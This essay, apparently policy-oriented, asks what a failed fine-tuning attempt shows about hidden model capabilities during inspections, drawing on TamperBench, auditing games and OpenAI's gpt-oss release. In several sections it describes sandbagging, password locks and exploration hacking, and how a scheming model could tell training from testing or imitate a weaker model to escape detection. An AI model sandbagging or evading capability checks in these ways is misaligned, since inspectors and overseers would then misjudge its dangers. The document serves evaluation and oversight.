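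Later benchmarks try to avoid the problem by searching over settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched separately for the best settings for each pair of model and attack. Current defences that developers add after the main training largely failed. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on jailbreak prompts.

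*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, can affect the result of fine-tuning. The paper used TOFU, a benchmark in which models unlearn facts about made-up authors, and varied the fine-tuning one setting at a time. With SGD, a simple optimiser, fine-tuning recovered nothing from any model. With Adafactor, another optimiser, it ruined every model's general performance. The paper concludes that neither of these runs tested robustness, but an inspector who had tried only SGD would have found no remaining knowledge in any model.

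The training data mattered too. Some models looked robust after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, but returned most of the forgotten content when the training data also included the forgotten examples. Training on indirect substitutes for those examples recovered far less. In the biology example, an inspector who keeps the real protocol secret and trains on harmless stand-ins is therefore using the weaker attack.

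The most recent claim of resistance comes from *DETER* (2026), which appeared in November. Its method suppresses a subject during the main training. The paper measures resistance by comparing the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to restore such a model with the number needed for one protected by filtering alone. The subject was medicine, and the fine-tuning lasted up to 100 steps. For each model, the testers used the learning rate that restored its performance fastest. They also used the same optimiser that had trained the model, because a mismatch makes fine-tuning weaker. An inspector would have to ask the owner which optimiser that was, or try several. Given what happened to TAR, it seems wise to wait for outside researchers to re-test the claim before relying on it.

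This suggests that a failed run under one set of settings is weak evidence about the others. For a small model, the inspector has enough compute to search the settings. Trying every combination of six learning rates, two optimisers, three mixtures of training data and three random seeds takes 108 runs. A run of 10,000 steps on a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* takes roughly ten GPU-hours, so the search would use about 1,080 of the inspector's 1,344 GPU-hours.

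If compute grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single run of that length would take about 1,450 GPU-hours for a model with a trillion weights. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which would lower this figure, but eight chips could not hold a model of that size for training anyway. A run of 16 steps would take only about 2.3 GPU-hours, and all 108 settings about 250. An inspector of a very large model could therefore search fairly widely for knowledge suppressed after training. The same 250 GPU-hours would not cover even one run long enough to show how hard it is to teach the model something it never knew.

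## What a failed fine-tuning attempt establishes

Suppose the inspector in the biology example trains the model for a week and Friday's score is still 20. Without further assumptions, the inspector can conclude only that these weights, trained by these methods with this budget and data, did not score above 20 on these tasks by Friday.

In the example, the inspector could report that a copy of the weights, trained for four days on eight chips with 100 demonstrations from ten specialists, answered 20 of 100 new questions correctly, against an agreed threshold of 80. The copy's true success rate on questions of this kind is probably between 13% and 29%, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain the shortfall, but poor training or a well-made lock could.

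Officials can easily lose the qualifications when they summarise the result. "The model cannot give expert help", for example, drops all of them. Without "these weights", the claim also covers models that the owner never handed over, and without "by this date", it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Five premises for a bound on the owner

A failed attempt puts an upper bound on what the owner could get the model to do only if five more premises hold: the inspector has the right weights, the training signal rewards full effort, the training covers every task where the ability may be hidden, the inspector's resources match the owner's, and tools would not extend what the model can do.

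The owner can support the premise about the weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of them before the visit. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, so the inspector can check that the file on the test machine is the declared one. A matching hash does not show that the declared file is the owner's best model, so the inspector also needs records of the owner's large training runs, or something like the verified hardware that Harack and colleagues propose.

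A training signal rewards full effort if a better answer always earns a higher reward or a lower loss. This is easy to check with an answer key. To check demonstrations, the inspector can mix them with the model's best attempts and ask specialists to rank them all without knowing which is which. If some of the model's attempts rank above the demonstrations, imitating the demonstrations could make the model perform below its ability. To check a grader, the inspector can submit answers already known to be good or bad and count the grader's mistakes.

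An inspector can defend coverage most easily by training on the disputed protocol itself and drawing the training and test questions from one large pool. An inspector who trains only on harmless substitutes for it needs evidence that the training carries over. The case of Oak, the model that hid only its hacking skill, shows that it may not.

The premise about resources is the hardest to support, because the owner's chips, data, staff and unpublished methods all count. Some gaps in resources may matter less than they appear to. OpenAI cut back the biology data for gpt-oss-120b but not for o4-mini, another of its models. After researchers removed refusals from both, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker who put the data back would not gain much quickly, though the two models differ in other ways too.

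To test the premise about tools, the inspector can add a browser, a document library and more attempts one at a time, and see whether the trained model's score changes. In its review of OpenAI's method, METR (2025) asked for plots of how scores change with computing time per question. A flat plot supports the premise only for the tools in the test.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. If the owner is hiding an ability and each premise independently has a 90% chance of holding, all five hold 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, the inspector could miss the ability.

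### Clymer's two kinds of bound

In a 2025 Redwood Research essay on elicitation, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two things that a capability test may be meant to bound. Human-bounding elicitation bounds what a person could achieve by modifying the model or building software around it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation bounds what the model itself might do if something it encounters in real use triggers behaviour it did not show in the test.

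Clymer thinks the human bound is conceptually simple when the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because it only requires comparing labour and skill. His contractors stay ahead of lone terrorists even as fine-tuning methods improve, since both groups read the same published research. But a model's owner also has unpublished results, which an inspector has not read.

The model's own behaviour is harder to bound. One approach is to argue that the model is not sandbagging. Clymer lists three kinds of evidence for this: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. In 2025 he thought models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning, but that will not hold for every later model. Sandbagging on only a few tasks also produces dips that stand out, while sandbagging on many makes ordinary training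 more likely to remove the habit.

An owner can avoid much of this dilemma by training the model to imitate a real weaker model, including which questions are easy or hard for that model. The red team did this with Cedar, and the blue team did not detect the imitation when it studied Cedar's transcripts.

An inspection therefore needs both bounds. A planted password is a problem of the model's behaviour, because it is an input that unlocks behaviour the test did not show. But the person who planted it is also a skilled adversary with full access to the weights.

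### Limited samples and imperfect demonstrations

If the inspector can't rule out sandbagging, the training has to remove it. Clymer breaks this into three claims: the model would underperform during training as well as in the test, the training signal would penalise this, and the training would then remove the behaviour.

A small sample weakens the claim that the model would also underperform during training, as in his example of ten tasks split evenly. A large sample has a different problem. Suppose the inspector trains on 500 tasks and the model underperforms on two of them. Those two tasks contribute little to the total loss, so training may not remove the behaviour. Underperforming on two tasks hardly changes the average score, but it matters a great deal if success at any one of the 500 would be dangerous.

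In supervised fine-tuning, the model also predicts the next token of an answer that somebody else wrote, whereas during the test it continues its own text. Clymer cites an argument by Fabien Roger that a scheming model could notice this difference, imitate the demonstrations as well as it can during training, and underperform whenever it is generating its own text. Models may well be able to notice, because they can usually predict fairly well what they would write.

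Clymer suggests watching for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them. In the biology example, the inspector would measure the loss on demonstrations left out of training. If the model predicts every step of an expert answer well but writes poor answers of its own, the inspector has a reason to keep trying. Roger suggests another remedy, splicing human passages into the model's own answers at irregular points so that the model can't predict who wrote the next token.

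Demonstrations can also be worse than what the model would do on its own. Clymer gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to copy the experts could lose a strategy that suits it. He thinks people can partly make up for this with effort, since a person can spend a week on an answer that a model writes in five minutes. Demonstrations may therefore be worse across most tasks only when models are far better than people. But a model can have a narrow advantage much sooner, such as recognising who runs an anonymous social media account from the writing style, which a human tester in a hurry probably couldn't do.

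Clymer thinks people can often counter exploration hacking, in which a model avoids its best strategies during reinforcement learning, by telling the model to try a specific strategy. He sketches an automated version in which one model proposes strategies that people would think of, another checks that the tested model carries them out competently, and a person steps in when the tested model does suspiciously badly. This works only for strategies that people can think of.

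Some abilities may be impossible to elicit through training. For example, a future model might learn on the job for a month by updating an internal memory, after acquiring this skill through practice over shorter periods. The standard training methods for such models have trouble with very long sequences, so an inspector might be unable to train the model to show this skill. A one-week visit would also be too short to observe a month of learning.

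### Stress tests only reach known ceilings

Clymer recommends checking these arguments on positive controls that hide an ability in different ways. If the method keeps working, researchers infer that it would also work on a real case that differs only slightly from the test models. He describes three limits to this approach.

Researchers designed every test model to underperform, so a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently to training. Clymer thinks a few varied examples would do much to settle this worry, because the reasons for expecting training to work depend little on how a model came to hide its abilities. That seems right for accidental underperformance, but it is less reassuring if the model's owner is looking for a kind of hiding that training does not remove.

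A model might also sandbag the stress test by holding back its skill at resisting training, and researchers would need a working elicitation method to discover that.

The remaining limit applies even if nobody is being deceptive. A stress test can show only that a method recovers performance up to a level that somebody has already observed. If nobody has seen the biology model, or any similar one, score above 60 on such questions, the inspector can't build a test model that hides a score of 90. Twenty successful tests on models that hide scores of up to 60 would leave the inspector unsure whether the method could bring out a score of 90.

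### Updating on a failure

The inspector can still say how much a failed run should change a reader's mind. Let *π* be the probability, before the run, that the model has the ability, and *m* the miss rate. If the run always fails when the ability is absent, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed run is

*πm / (πm + 1 − π)*

Suppose *π* is 30% and *m* is 50%. In 1,000 such inspections, 300 models would have the ability, and the inspectors would miss it in 150 of them. Fine-tuning would also fail to produce the ability in all 700 models without it. Of the 850 failed attempts, 150, or 18%, would be on models that have the ability.

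The two states will probably start from different probabilities. The table gives the remaining chance that the ability is present after a failed run.

| Chance before the run | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% | 57% |

If fine-tuning misses a hidden capability 90% of the time, a failed attempt barely changes any state's estimate of whether the owner is hiding one. If the miss rate is 10%, even a suspicious state that starts at 60% ends at 13%. The states need to agree on the miss rate, even if they disagree before the inspection about how honest the owner is.

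The formula assumes that training never teaches the ability to a model that lacked it. If training taught it to one in five such models, fewer of the failures would come from models without the ability, and the 18% would rise to 21%.

A second method helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. Two methods that each miss half of the hidden abilities would together miss a quarter if their failures were independent, which would cut the 18% to about 10%. If both failed on the same models, it would stay at 18%. Jang and colleagues found test models that did not improve under reinforcement learning but recovered with supervised fine-tuning, so the miss rate depends on the method and it is worth trying both.

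### How little is known about the miss rate

If a method finds the hidden ability in all *n* test models, the highest miss rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one for which

*(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05*

| Test models, no misses | Highest compatible miss rate | Chance the ability is present after a failure, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 18% |
| 15 | 18% | 7% |
| 23 | 12% | 5% |
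| 59 | 5% | 2% |

The first row matches *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which training on the task itself worked on all four sandbagging models, including the two in its practice game. The table gives worst-case figures. If every miss rate had seemed equally likely at the start, four successes would make the expected miss rate about 17%, and the chance in the last column would be 7% instead of 18%. But somebody who has to defend a conclusion to a rival state can't rely on the more favourable figure.

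An inspection can also have a much higher miss rate than the method it uses. In the final game, the blue team missed Oak, one of two sandbagging models, because it ran out of time. Two models are too few to estimate a miss rate. An inspector should therefore measure the miss rate of the whole procedure, including the deadline and the people.

Test models that share an origin provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose an inspector has 15 test models, five made from each of three base models, and the correlation between results within each group is 0.5. By a standard approximation, the 15 models provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and the highest miss rate compatible with the results rises from 18% to about 45%.

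The auditing games paper also warns that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. It suggests that the second kind could be easier to detect, since a model that has to reason about sandbagging may reveal that it is doing so.

An owner who hides an ability on purpose is a worse problem, because the owner can rehearse the inspection, discard every lock that fails and hand over the model with one that holds. Suppose each new kind of lock has an independent 10% chance of surviving the inspector's method. An owner who tries 20 kinds has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, so the method's 10% miss rate on randomly chosen locks would greatly understate how often it fails against this owner. The inspector can make rehearsal harder by keeping some of the methods, demonstrations and settings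 secret until the visit.

### Positive controls during the inspection

These problems are smaller if the inspector measures the miss rate on positive controls similar to the model under inspection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task, and the gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The password could not hint at how to do the task. An inspector could adopt the same rules, and should also run the procedure on an unaltered model, as Jang and colleagues did, to show that the training works when nothing resists it.

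The most informative control is probably a second copy of the inspected model. Half of the inspection team would lock a harmless skill in the copy, one the model openly shows, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. The other half would try to recover the skill without knowing how it was locked. Unlike a small public model, the copy has the same size, architecture and training history as the inspected model. If each control took 20 GPU-hours, 23 of them would use about a third of the inspector's week on eight chips. For a model with a trillion weights, the inspector might manage only one or two such controls and would have to use smaller models for the rest.

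Some controls will fail. An inspector who misses the ability in 2 of 20 controls has an observed miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28% at the same confidence. If the chance that the ability is present was 30% before a failed run, it could still be as high as 11% afterward. If the inspector changes the procedure to catch the two missed models, those models no longer count as evidence, and the revised procedure needs new controls.

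### Safety margins and repeat tests

Clymer accepts a method that recovers most but not all of an ability, as long as a safety margin covers the shortfall. An inspector can build the margin from measured parts. Suppose the controls ended up to 12 points below their known best scores, the owner's larger budget would add another 15 points, and the allowance for sampling error on 100 questions is 8 points. The margin is then 35 points, so the Friday score would have to be below 45 for the inspector to judge the model below a threshold of 80.

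With this margin, an owner who has hidden nothing would fail the inspection if its model scored 50 after training, even though the model may never be able to reach 80. More questions and better controls shrink the margin, so such an owner has a reason to give the inspector more time.

A margin does not help when fine-tuning misses a hidden ability completely. If a lock holds through the whole week, the score stays at 20 whether the hidden ability would score 50 or 95. The inspection report therefore needs both a margin for abilities that the method recovers only in part and a miss rate for those it does not recover at all.

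Both also go out of date. Clymer doubts that any group of testers can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community over the coming years. He suggests treating a changing situation as a series of fixed periods and testing again in each. This works while the weights stay on secure servers, because the developer can respond when a new test finds a dangerous ability, but nobody can withdraw the model after a public release or a theft.

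For two states, this suggests a certificate with an expiry date. If better methods made every GPU-hour three times as productive each year (an invented figure), and each tenfold increase in compute added 5 points, the owner would gain about 5 points in two years. A further allowance of 5 points would then last about two years.

The two states could also keep a sealed copy of the inspected weights that they can open only together, so that later inspectors could apply new methods to the same model. They could also run the new methods on the original inspector's controls. If a new method recovers an ability that the old method missed in a control, the earlier certificates need to be reviewed. The quick reversal over tamper-resistant safeguards suggests that this could happen within months.

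### When a failure is enough to act on

Governments and companies rarely have proof when they make decisions, and a failed fine-tuning attempt by capable people with a large budget can be enough to act on. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b partly on that basis. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking.

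The strongest support for this decision is that OpenAI's testers were better equipped than the attackers they stood in for, as the human bound requires. OpenAI had also trained the model itself, so it had little reason to fear that somebody had planted a lock. The company also asked whether the release would add much to what other open-weight models already offered, a question that needs no upper bound. It concluded that the release would not, because an existing model was already close on most of the biology tests.

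The outside review revealed that people who check the scores still can't tell whether they fall below OpenAI's thresholds, which weakens the argument. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and considers five of the urgent ones implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The biology example is better in this respect because both states agreed on a threshold of 80 before the test.

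The criteria mattered because the biology case depended on few tests. METR notes that o3, which OpenAI considered close to the "High" threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, missing only on ProtocolQA. An outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it imperfectly reflects real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

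METR's review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. An inspector trying to bound what a state could do with a model would have to consider an actor of that kind. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

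How much certainty a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If clearing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as refusing to clear a harmless one, clearing is the better choice when the chance that the model has the ability is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If that chance was 30% before the fine-tuning attempt, a failed run lowers it below that threshold if the miss rate is below 23%. Twelve relevant controls without a miss would support a miss rate that low at 95% confidence, but the four from the auditing games would not.

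A mistake also does less harm if someone can correct it. OpenAI could not take back its weights, and Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each adding only a little capability, could push open models to a dangerous level. A certificate can expire after a year, so an inspector can justify issuing one on weaker evidence than a public release would need. But the same failed run that supported OpenAI's release would not support a claim about what a state could do with its own model unless it came with good controls and a measured allowance for the owner's advantage.
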